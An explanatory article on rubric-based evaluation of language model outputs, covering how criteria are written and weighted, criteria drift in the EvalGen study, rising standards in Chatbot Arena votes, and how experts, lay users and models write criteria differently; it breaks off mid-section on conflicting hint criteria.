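# Language models as writers of evaluation criteria, and the risk of overfitting to the outputs they judge

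## Criteria, rubrics and judges: the parts of an evaluation

Rubric-based evaluation grades open-ended work by language models, such as advice, summaries and research reports, against a written list of requirements. A language model is an AI program that produces text in reply to a written instruction (the prompt). The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, and teachers grade essays in much the same way. Developers now often use a language model to do the grading as well, since they may have thousands of outputs to check, and many also have a model write the requirements, which is cheap. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether those requirements are good and whether they still work on outputs that the model writing them never saw.

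### One task and four criteria

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked dietitians, ordinary users and language models to write requirements for answers to a question about breakfast. The user in the prompt wants to manage their blood sugar by cutting down on added sugar and refined carbohydrates, eat more fibre, and have a quick breakfast. They ask whether a cinnamon-flavoured cereal is a good or bad choice, and about allergens, dietary restrictions and substitutes. The prompt doesn't mention diabetes, but a person with diabetes could easily have written it.

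Suppose a model replies that the cereal is a poor choice because of its sugar, and suggests a bran cereal with 8% of the daily value for added sugar and 20% of the daily value for fibre. (The daily value is the reference amount for one day on American food labels. The reply is made up for illustration.) Call this output answer A. Answer B also advises against the cereal and lists its allergens, but recommends a granola that has plenty of fibre and 30% of the daily value for added sugar. Four criteria, with weights for their importance, separate the two:

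| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any substitute has less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar | 5 | met | not met |
| Any substitute has at least 10% of the daily value for fibre | 3 | met | met |
| The answer names the allergens in the cinnamon cereal | 3 | not met | met |
| The answer opens with a verdict on the cereal | 1 | met | met |

A criterion is one stated requirement that an output either meets or fails. A rubric is the set of criteria for one task, often with weights. A dietitian in the study wrote the sugar and fibre thresholds as a single criterion, along with one for protein. The table separates them because an answer can easily meet one threshold and miss another, and a single yes or no would hide that.

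### Why free text needs criteria

Some questions need no rubric because a program can compare the output with an answer key, as when the correct answer is the name of a material. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, contrast such questions with the reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web, which can be good in many different ways. The breakfast question is a smaller example. One good answer might recommend bran and another eggs, and the two could share hardly a sentence.

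Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Szymanski and colleagues note that these measures often miss what matters in tasks that depend on context. Here, an answer could match the reference almost word for word and still get the sugar figure wrong.

Another option is to skip the criteria and ask a model which of two answers is better, but presentation can sway its verdict. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of outputs and deliberately kept hard cases, including pairs in which the worse output was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better output 40.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This shows that an overall impression can mislead badly, although the figure doesn't measure the model's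 accuracy on ordinary pairs because the researchers favored hard ones.

Rubrics differ in how far they break the impression up. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, describe three levels of detail:

- A holistic rubric leads to one overall mark, say 7 out of 10 for the breakfast answer.
- An analytic rubric has separate marks for separate qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, each perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5.
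- An atomic rubric consists of single yes/no items, like the table above.

Much of the recent research uses yes/no items, partly because people and models agree on them more often. When Sharma and colleagues let models choose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", agreement with human graders was 0.53 to 0.57, measured by macro F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1). With two verdicts, it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Some of that gain is probably because three options offer more ways to disagree than two.

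Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, found a similar pattern on 100 chatbot conversations. Their model matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no item about factual accuracy and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded scales, where it was still usually within one step of the label. Because they had only one yes/no item, they caution against using these results to rank the formats.

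### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights:

$$
\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}
$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The weights of 5, 3 and 1 in the breakfast rubric follow *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically and labels each criterion critical, major or minor.

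The positive weights in the breakfast rubric add up to 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12. Answer A misses only the allergens, so it scores (5 + 3 + 1)/12 = 0.75. Answer B misses only the sugar limit, so it scores (3 + 3 + 1)/12 ≈ 0.58. With equal weights both answers would score 0.75, and leaving out the allergen list would count the same as recommending something sugary to someone who is trying to avoid sugar.

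*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that equal weights are still common and criticizes them for treating every verdict as equally reliable. A model can check length or format almost without error but is much less reliable on tone or helpfulness. A weight can therefore represent how much a criterion matters or how far to trust the verdict on it, and a criterion can rank high on one and low on the other.

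Some rubrics also contain penalties. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors. Suppose the breakfast rubric had a penalty of −5 for telling the user to stop taking medication. An answer that did this but otherwise matched answer A would score 4/12 instead of 9/12. The denominator stays at 12, so a perfect answer still scores 1. If an answer's score is negative, Rao and Callison-Burch set it to 0.

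### Four jobs that one model can hold

A score requires someone or something to do four separate jobs: produce the output, write the criteria, turn the criteria into checks that a computer can run, and apply those checks.

Turning a criterion into a check is a separate step. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) use the word "assertion" for a runnable check that returns true or false. An assertion can be ordinary code or a prompt to a language model. For the allergen criterion, the code might search the output for "wheat", "milk" and "soy". This takes almost no compute, but it would pass an answer that says "I don't know whether it contains wheat". A prompt that asks a model whether the answer names the cereal's allergens should catch that, but it relies on the model's reading. A model that decides whether an output meets a criterion is called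 a judge, or elsewhere in the literature a "verifier", "grader" or "scoring agent". In EvalGen, the tool that Shankar and colleagues built, one model suggests criteria from the prompt, the user edits them, and a second model writes several candidate assertions for each.

The remedy depends on which job went wrong, but the final score looks the same in every case. If nobody wrote an allergen criterion, even a perfect judge will not deduct anything for missing allergens. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that in legal work, too, an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is absent from its rubric. If the criterion exists but the code searches for the wrong words, the assertion is at fault. If the assertion is sound but the judge misreads the answer, a better judge would help.

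People can do any of these jobs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) set out the four ways of dividing two of them, writing the rubric and scoring with it, between clinicians and models. They recommend that models write and apply rubrics for routine checks, and that clinicians write some of the rubrics that models apply, to keep the evaluation tied to expert judgement. They reject having a model write the rubric and a clinician score with it, because this uses clinicians' expensive time on scoring, which the researchers see as the less valuable task.

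The same model often has more than one role in an evaluation. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced the outputs and were also three of the five models that wrote criteria. In the main experiments with Rubricon, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and some of the sample outputs that guided them, while GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same family, was the judge. These overlaps can lead to self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its model family's outputs higher than they deserve.

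### Why models came to write the criteria

The main reason is the amount of expert time that rubrics take. The breakfast rubric is no use for a question about Crohn's disease, so a test with a thousand tasks may need a thousand rubrics. For HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, by Chen and colleagues' count. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours of human labour on a benchmark of 101 tasks, roughly 28 hours per task. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of 872 legal tasks, three experts in turn worked on the reference answer and rubric for each task, at a total cost of about $154,000.

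Shah and colleagues give the most direct comparison of what human-written and model-written rubrics cost. They studied Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical visits into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians needed an average of 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed the study's validation check, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each.

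The ratio of more than a thousand to one slightly overstates the clinicians' disadvantage, because their time includes reading the case, comparing outputs and checking that the rubric worked, and the model's rubrics were not checked this way. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, also paid for the study and employs or contracts several of its authors. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate a difference that large.

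Many projects divide the writing of criteria between models and people. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, a model drafted each rubric and experts then wrote the detailed criteria, usually 15 to 40 per task. Sharma and colleagues didn't use model drafts at all, because they thought people who start from a model's list might stay too close to it.

### Before or after seeing outputs

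Authors write prompt-only criteria (also called *a priori*) from the task alone, before seeing any output. They write or change output-informed criteria (*a posteriori*) after seeing outputs. In the breakfast rubric, the sugar limit and the allergen criterion are prompt-only, because a dietitian can set the limit after reading the question and the user asks about allergens outright. The requirement to open with a verdict is output-informed, because it came from a dietitian who had just read an output that did so.

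There are reasons for writing criteria either before or after seeing the outputs. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write from the instruction alone, so that nobody could tailor a criterion to a particular output. However, Shankar and colleagues watched developers discover what they wanted only while grading, and called the resulting change in a grader's criteria "criteria drift". Criteria written after seeing the outputs may overfit, agreeing with sound judgement on those outputs but less well on new ones.

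Timing can also confound a comparison between rubric authors. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study read three to five competing outputs and marked the best and the worst before writing anything, while the model wrote from the case materials alone. If the resulting rubrics differ, we can't tell from that design whether the author or the timing caused the difference.

### How researchers test a rubric

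Researchers mostly rely on two tests, and both compare the rubric's scores with human judgement.

Preference accuracy is the share of output pairs on which a rubric agrees with a person. The person picks the better of two outputs for the same task, and the researchers check whether the rubric gives that output the higher score. Random guessing gets about 50%.

**Rank correlation with expert rubrics.** A judge scores the same outputs with the rubric under test and with an expert's rubric, which produces two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

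Take four outputs that the expert's rubric ranks A, B, C, D and the new rubric ranks A, C, B, D. Two outputs are each one place off. If $d$ is the difference between an output's two ranks and $n$ is the number of outputs, then, when there are no ties,

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8
$$

Shah and colleagues use a related measure, Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of outputs that two rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. The two rankings here agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because tau and ρ are calculated differently, their values are not directly comparable.

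Neither test evaluates the criteria themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank the same outputs in the same order while stressing different things. A breakfast rubric that checked only for fibre might rank answers well as long as the high-fibre answers were also low in sugar, but fail on a granola high in both.

The choice of test outputs matters for the same reason. Tkachenko and colleagues computed their rank correlations on eight held-out outputs per task, meaning outputs that were not used to build the rubrics. Some of these came from stronger models than the one that wrote the criteria.

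## Criteria drift: how grading changes the standard

Researchers still build on the idea of criteria drift, in which the act of grading outputs changes the grader's criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026), an audit of grading criteria, names the EvalGen study by Shankar and colleagues as its closest precedent. Drift makes it harder for a person to simply approve criteria written by a model, because the person may not yet know what they want.

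### The EvalGen study

The nine participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, all with experience building products on language models. They could change the task, but by default GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each in one sentence. The prompt required entities that a knowledge base like Wikipedia would contain, and it excluded hashtags. Participants saw the outputs for 100 tweets and had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks, thinking aloud as they worked.

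Six participants asked GPT-4 to suggest criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion before asking, and two graded some outputs before looking at any criteria. All nine edited the suggested list, then gave outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen used these grades to choose among the candidate checks.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how closely EvalGen's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. But such a list can still be incomplete. One of the two participants who graded first said they couldn't have extracted all the rules from the prompt. Another, who had started from the suggested criteria, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

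Shankar and colleagues call the problem a catch-22. Participants needed some idea of what counts as bad before they could give an output a thumbs down, but they often got that idea by looking at an output and asking what was wrong with it. They started with rough criteria, graded a few outputs, improved the criteria, and then reviewed their earlier grades, which several participants wanted to change.

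In *iRULER* (2026), people refined their own essay rubrics while using them. One participant found that writing the rubric kept clarifying what they wanted to evaluate, which suggests that people learn what they want partly by writing criteria and not only by seeing outputs. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

### New criteria and new readings of old ones

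Drift took two forms in the EvalGen study. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

In the clearest case of reinterpretation, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns (names such as "Nike", not common nouns such as "shoe"). At first, both failed any output with even one entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied from output to output, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

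Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained #Nike, one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted it there without the # symbol. GPT-4 wrote the same code for both, which only checked for the # character. This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and further grading couldn't fix the mismatch because all the candidate checks had the same flaw. A third participant noticed only while grading that the outputs handled hashtags inconsistently, and began to rethink the rule.

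Drift can also make earlier grades misleading. One of the proper-noun participants twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. As a result, EvalGen was choosing checks to fit a standard the participant no longer held.

### What participants thought of code and judges

Participants generally wanted code to check formatting, counts and the presence or absence of particular phrases, and a judge for anything fuzzier. One sometimes preferred a judge because code is too strict when an output has an unexpected format. Five didn't fully trust their own grades, since some criteria, such as a word limit, are harder for a person to assess by eye than for a program to check.

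Participants also wanted to verify code-based and judge-based checks differently. For code-based checks, several wanted to read the code and pick the best version themselves, which they thought would be quicker than grading more outputs. One said this would work for about ten lines of code, and that for anything longer they would look at the results instead. Participants found judge-based checks harder to trust, partly because they found them harder to edit. Three doubted how well these checks would work in a live product, and another asked whether maintaining them would mean repeating the whole process.

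The hashtag case suggests one reason to prefer code when it can check the criterion. A developer who reads the code can see that it looks only for the # character and notice that this isn't what they meant. If the developer instead prompts a judge to reject hashtags, the interpretation depends on the judge, and the developer may take longer to notice a misunderstanding.

At the end, Shankar and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the checks matched their grades. Four agreed to some degree, four disagreed and one was neutral. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

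The study shows that drift happens, but not how common it is. Its sample was small, and most participants graded outputs for a task someone else had given them. A developer who had spent months on their own product might start with firmer criteria. More importantly, nobody checked whether the revised criteria were better than the originals.

### When drift is learning and when it lowers the bar

A revised criterion may express a standard that the grader already held but hadn't put into words, or it may excuse whatever the model happens to do. One way to tell is to ask the grader for a reason that doesn't mention how often the model fails, such as "Readers need the company's name, and the # symbol is clutter" rather than "The model usually gets one of them wrong."

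*MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, contains a strict version of this rule. Its instructions for revising a criterion allow the reviser to use an output to spot unclear wording, but not to redefine the target or weaken a requirement that the output fails to meet. The reviser could clarify what the hashtag rule means, for example, but could not change "all" to "most". The instructions also forbid adding requirements, which seems too strict for a developer at an early stage, who looks at outputs largely to find new kinds of failure.

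The participants' choice in the proper-noun case can be partly defended. The prompt asked for well-known entities, not proper nouns, and Wikipedia has articles on many common nouns. Suppose an output lists Nike, Serena Williams and "climate change" (this example and the next are made up). It arguably does what the prompt asked, so a rule that fails it is too narrow, and a participant who relaxed the rule for that reason would have learned something.

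But changing "all" to "most" is the wrong fix. Suppose another output lists Nike, Serena Williams and "morning run". The last item is no more a well-known entity than "lunch" is, yet the output passes because two of its three entities are proper nouns. If "most" means more than half and the model lists at most three entities, the revision changes the verdict only for lists with two proper nouns out of three. It allows one common noun in a full list, whether or not that noun belongs there. A better revision would keep "all" and change the definition, for example to "every entity has an entry in a knowledge base".

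This way of testing a criterion comes from education. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, proposes two searches to check whether a set of criteria is sufficient. The first is for a piece of work, real or invented, that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion. The second is for one that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. In the example, "climate change" counts against the old rule and "morning run" against the new one. Because an evaluator can invent such cases, the test doesn't depend on what the model under evaluation tends to produce.

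On the available evidence, the change looks more like lowering the standard. Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. But they don't report the two participants' full reasoning, and a developer could reasonably decide that one stray entry is harmless if readers can ignore it.

When an output must pass every check, as in EvalGen, adding a criterion gives it one more way to fail. With a weighted score, adding a criterion can make grading stricter or more lenient, depending on the criterion. Answer B in the breakfast example scored 7/12, or about 0.58. If we add a criterion of weight 3 that practically every answer meets, such as mentioning the cereal by name, the same answer's score rises to 10/15, or about 0.67.

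### Teachers who revise while marking

Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers updating a rubric to reflect common errors. They cite *Gradescope* (2017), which presents a marking system whose rubric evolves as the teacher grades. By then, instructors at 200 institutions had used the system on more than 10 million pages of student work. A teacher who notices a trend can add a rubric item or cancel a deduction, and the software then applies the change to every exam already marked, according to the University of Dayton's *Simplify with Gradescope*.

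This solves the problem of stale grades, because every student ends up under the same rubric, but it doesn't show whether the change was right. Half a class might lose a mark for leaving out the units in a physics answer, and the teacher might then cancel the deduction. If the question asked only for a number, the deduction was unfair and the teacher has learned something about the question. If the question asked for units, cancelling the deduction lowers the standard. The Dayton article mentions both fairer assessment and fewer student complaints as benefits of such changes, but only fairer assessment is a reason to think the new rubric is better.

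Sadler gives reasons to think that much of what teachers discover while marking is real. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from such lists, so any usable rubric leaves out most possible criteria. A teacher will eventually meet an essay whose quality depends on something that isn't in the rubric. Sadler also argues that teachers work out what a criterion means partly by reading students' work, so they can't fully settle its meaning beforehand.

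Markers may also use criteria to justify a grade they have already chosen. Sadler describes markers who decide on an overall grade and then adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total matches it. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while marking and found that they judged work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did used them mostly afterwards, to refine, check or justify a judgement.

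Whether this is a problem depends on how much we trust the overall judgement. Sadler is inclined to trust it, and thinks a fixed list of criteria can distort it. If he is right, criteria should usually improve when people revise them to match their overall impressions. But people's overall impressions of AI outputs can be badly wrong, for instance when they prefer a worse answer because it is longer or sounds more confident. Revising the criteria to match would then write the mistake into the rubric.

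### Whether criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs will keep arriving. They compare this with the law, where a US Supreme Court justice in a 1964 obscenity case declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote that he knew it when he saw it.

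The later history only partly supports them. According to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, the Court's position remained scattered until 1973, when it finally wrote down criteria in the three-part test of *Miller v. California*. But the test refers to community standards, so its application can change while its wording stays the same. Courts are also a demanding model to follow, because judges publish their reasons and have to answer to earlier decisions, while a developer who changes "all" to "most" in a criterion usually leaves no record of why.

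Some evidence suggests that criteria settle in AI evaluation too. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows experts who helped write criteria for a chatbot. The criteria became more descriptive when the experts first reviewed them, but nobody made major structural changes after the experts had used the chatbot directly. This suggests that the big changes may come early, though it is only one project, and people can apply criteria more strictly or more leniently without changing their structure.

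### Telling drift from noise

People also grade the same thing differently at different times for no apparent reason. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate two sets of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher's second set repeated one idea from the first without warning.

Agreement between the two ratings of this repeated idea was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean identical ratings). The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. The typical error of a single rating was 1.585 points. For a change in one person's rating to stand out from noise at the 95% level, it has to exceed

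$$
1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4 \text{ points,}
$$

where the $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both ratings contain error. That is almost half of the scale.

Zhang, Wang and Chen present this as drift, but their results are probably better evidence of noise. They found no significant change in how much weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities, roughly as one would expect if the underlying criteria had not changed. The EvalGen study had no repeated items, so some of the grades that participants wanted to change may also reflect noise. Its evidence for drift is stronger where participants said what they were changing and why, as with the proper nouns. Repeating a few already graded outputs without telling participants would help to separate drift from noise.

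### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

With enough votes, noise averages out and a shift in standards becomes visible. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad. The data cover 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on "frozen" pairs, in which neither model's version changed.

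For the same frozen pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Their model of a vote explains why this needn't affect rankings. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let $r$ be the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then

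$$
\text{the vote is "both are bad" if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r.
$$

Suppose the two answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both but would still rank the first above the second. The 2024 data are consistent with this, since "both are bad" votes kept rising while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

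Several findings suggest that the voters caused the rise. The share rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, so the rise didn't come only from harsher people joining. Newcomers were harsher too, from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts can't easily explain the rise, since the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Nor can the website changes that the researchers could date. Voters weren't simply reacting to the previous comparison, because meeting a strong model in one comparison didn't make them harsher in the next.

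This effect is broader than the criteria drift in the EvalGen study. Arena voters had no written criteria, and their standard rose, whereas participants in the proper-noun task relaxed theirs. Both changes probably happened because people judge an output partly against others they have seen. Participants who saw 100 outputs from one fairly weak model came to expect less of it, while Arena voters came to expect more over a year of rapid progress.

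The Arena data can't confirm that explanation. Model quality rose almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. The data also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or just got better at spotting flaws. The log doesn't contain the prompts or answers, it identifies voters by network address, and it covers people who like comparing chatbots. It also ends in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

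The researchers found a way to correct for the shift. For 18 frozen models with many votes, they measured the trend on each model's own pairs, which averaged 1.40 points a month. They then used only the pairs that didn't include a given model to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, and subtracted that amount from the model's trend. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Without the correction, someone tracking these models would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse.

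An evaluator with a rubric can do something similar by saving a few outputs and regrading them every few months and whenever the criteria change. If grades fall by 6 points on the saved outputs and by 7 on a product's new outputs, the product has probably declined by only about 1 point. Chen, Zheng and Zhu note that saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference than their frozen models, which were still given new prompts. They also advise against removing all drift. If users' needs have really grown, a score under the old standard won't reflect this, so they suggest reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

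Such checks are still necessary when a model does the grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that upgrading a judge to a newer version in the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts found in the study.

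## What experts, lay users and models write before and after seeing outputs

Most EvalGen participants settled on criteria and graded outputs in quick succession, so the study can't show what criteria they would have written from the prompt alone. Szymanski and colleagues instead had experts, lay users and language models write criteria from a prompt, then showed them three outputs and asked them to add to and revise their criteria. They also compared the criteria across the three groups.

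### How the study worked

The experts were five dietitians, with an average of twelve years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. Of the ten lay users, five had used nutrition services and five had received help from a maths tutor or teaching assistant. None of the experts had written criteria for a language model before, and only one lay user had.

Everyone worked on three prompts in one field. The nutrition prompts were the breakfast question, a question from a woman with Crohn's disease (an inflammatory bowel disease) about which foods to eat and avoid, and a request from a 230-pound man for a weight-loss diet. In the maths prompts, students asked for hints on a half-solved equation, feedback on their solution to a problem about two cars, and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

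People spent about ten minutes per prompt on their first criteria, then about fifteen minutes reading the outputs and revising. In 2024, the three models that had produced the outputs, along with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote criteria in the same two steps. Three researchers then sorted all the criteria into themes.

### What each group asked for

These examples, shortened here, are typical of the three groups:

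| Prompt | Expert | Lay user | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugars in the cereal and their impact |
| Weight loss | Don't include ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
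| Two cars | Tell the student they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions that re-teach it | Use appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations |
| Quadratic formula | Give the standard form, $ax^2 + bx + c$ | Start with a brief introduction to quadratic equations | State the formula correctly |

The experts often gave thresholds and exclusions that a judge could apply without knowing much about nutrition, but the model's weight-loss criterion requires the judge to decide which diets are harmful. One output in the study recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian then ruled out both. A judge that saw nothing wrong with those diets would pass this output under the model's criterion, but not under the dietitian's.

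Experts also asked for things the prompt didn't hint at. Three of the five dietitians wanted the answer about weight loss to include questions about the man's goals, such as how much he wanted to lose and by when, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024). Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each that required follow-up questions. The models wrote no such criteria before or after seeing outputs.

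Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer, so they asked for price comparisons, short answers, plain language, bullet points and diagrams. They rarely wrote criteria about mathematical accuracy, which is unsurprising for people who needed a tutor.

The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. If it mentioned blood sugar, they required the answer to address blood sugar. Restating the prompt is still a useful check, because people overlook parts of it. The breakfast prompt included a request about allergens, but one expert added a criterion for them only after noticing that an output had left them out. Only the models wrote criteria on whether an explanation suited the student's school year. They also wrote more criteria about mathematical accuracy than the teachers did, with 8.6 per model and 2.8 per teacher before seeing outputs.

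Models also wrote more criteria overall than experts. The published averages add up to about 27 criteria per model for the three nutrition prompts and 26 for the three maths prompts, compared with about 22 and 14 per expert. So the length of a list is a poor guide to whether it includes the criteria an expert would want.

### Specific criteria can still be wrong

The experts' criteria were more specific, but that does not necessarily make them better, since two dietitians set different minimums for protein at breakfast. One wanted at least 8 grams per serving, and the other wanted at least 10% of the daily value, which is 5 grams under the American daily value of 50 grams. A cereal with 6 grams would meet the second minimum but not the first.

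The problem about the two cars shows a more serious weakness. The cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles an hour, and the question is where they meet. The student set the two distances equal, wrote $40t = 60t$, and somehow got $t = 40/60$, or two thirds of an hour. The correct equation is

$$
40t + 60t = 120,
$$

which gives $t = 1.2$ hours and a meeting point 48 miles from where the slower car started.

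The teacher's criterion in the table is that the student should have subtracted instead of dividing. That is a fair comment on the algebra, but the main mistake is the equation itself, because subtracting gives $20t = 0$, which would mean the cars meet before they leave. An output could meet this criterion and still leave the student with the wrong equation.

Other participants covered what this criterion missed. According to Szymanski and colleagues, another teacher wanted the answer to explain why the speeds are added, which addresses the real error. A lay user wanted it to also calculate the distance, which the question asked for and the student had forgotten. The model's criterion in the table would catch neither problem, since a wrong solution can have neat notation and clear steps.

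### What they added after reading the outputs

The table shows the average number of criteria per author on selected topics, summed over the three prompts in each field. The first figure is for criteria written from the prompt, and the second is for criteria added or revised after the author saw outputs.

| Topic | Experts | Lay users | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition: diet safety | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
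| Nutrition: understandable output | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: dietary management | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 3.6 → 8.2 |
| Maths: hinting strategy | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 2.0 → 0.4 |
| Maths: visual formatting | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |

The models' average fell from 1.2 to 0.2 because they wrote few new diet-safety criteria after reading the outputs, not because they deleted earlier ones. Each average covers five authors, so 0.2 is a single criterion. The five dietitians wrote six diet-safety criteria between them from the prompts, and so did the five models. After reading the outputs, the dietitians wrote ten more and the models wrote one.

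The dietitians had good reason to write more, since one output recommended diets they considered potentially harmful. They also objected to vague wording, and one required the answer to call added sugar "high", not "likely high", when it is above 20% of the daily value. Teachers wanted missing steps filled in. Lay users asked which suggested diets would help with losing weight and which with building muscle.

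The models' new criteria mostly described what the outputs already contained. For example, after an output mentioned hydration, GPT-4o added a criterion that the response should recommend staying hydrated. This tendency probably also explains the increase in criteria about dietary management, since the outputs contained a lot of dietary advice. Szymanski and colleagues found that the models didn't add criteria for missing or problematic content.

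Different instructions may explain part of this difference. People noted what they liked, disliked or would change in each output before they revised their criteria. The models were prompted only to refine the initial criteria or create new ones after reviewing the outputs, with no instruction to look for faults. A model that had to list each output's errors and omissions first might well have written different criteria.

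Szymanski and colleagues report that people rarely changed their existing criteria and mostly added new ones on the same themes. In the EvalGen study, by contrast, five of the nine participants reinterpreted existing criteria. The tasks may explain the difference. EvalGen's participants had to pass or fail outputs one after another, which quickly reveals a criterion that is too strict, whereas the dietitians and teachers read only three outputs per prompt and didn't have to judge each one.

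### Where experts and models disagreed

In two cases, a model and an expert wrote criteria that pull in opposite directions. Both arose after they had read the outputs.

The first concerns the glycemic index, a measure of how much a food raises blood sugar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to it, while a dietitian didn't want the term used at all. The dietitian may have wanted to avoid jargon, though the paper doesn't give a reason. An answer might satisfy both by saying that refined grains raise blood sugar quickly, but a strict judge would fail it on the model's criterion.

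The conflict over hints is harder to resolve. The student had asked for hints without the answer. A teacher wanted the response to stop at the first step, because the student doesn't need the later steps until the first is done. GPT-4o wrote a criterion requiring a step-by-step breakdown of the next steps.

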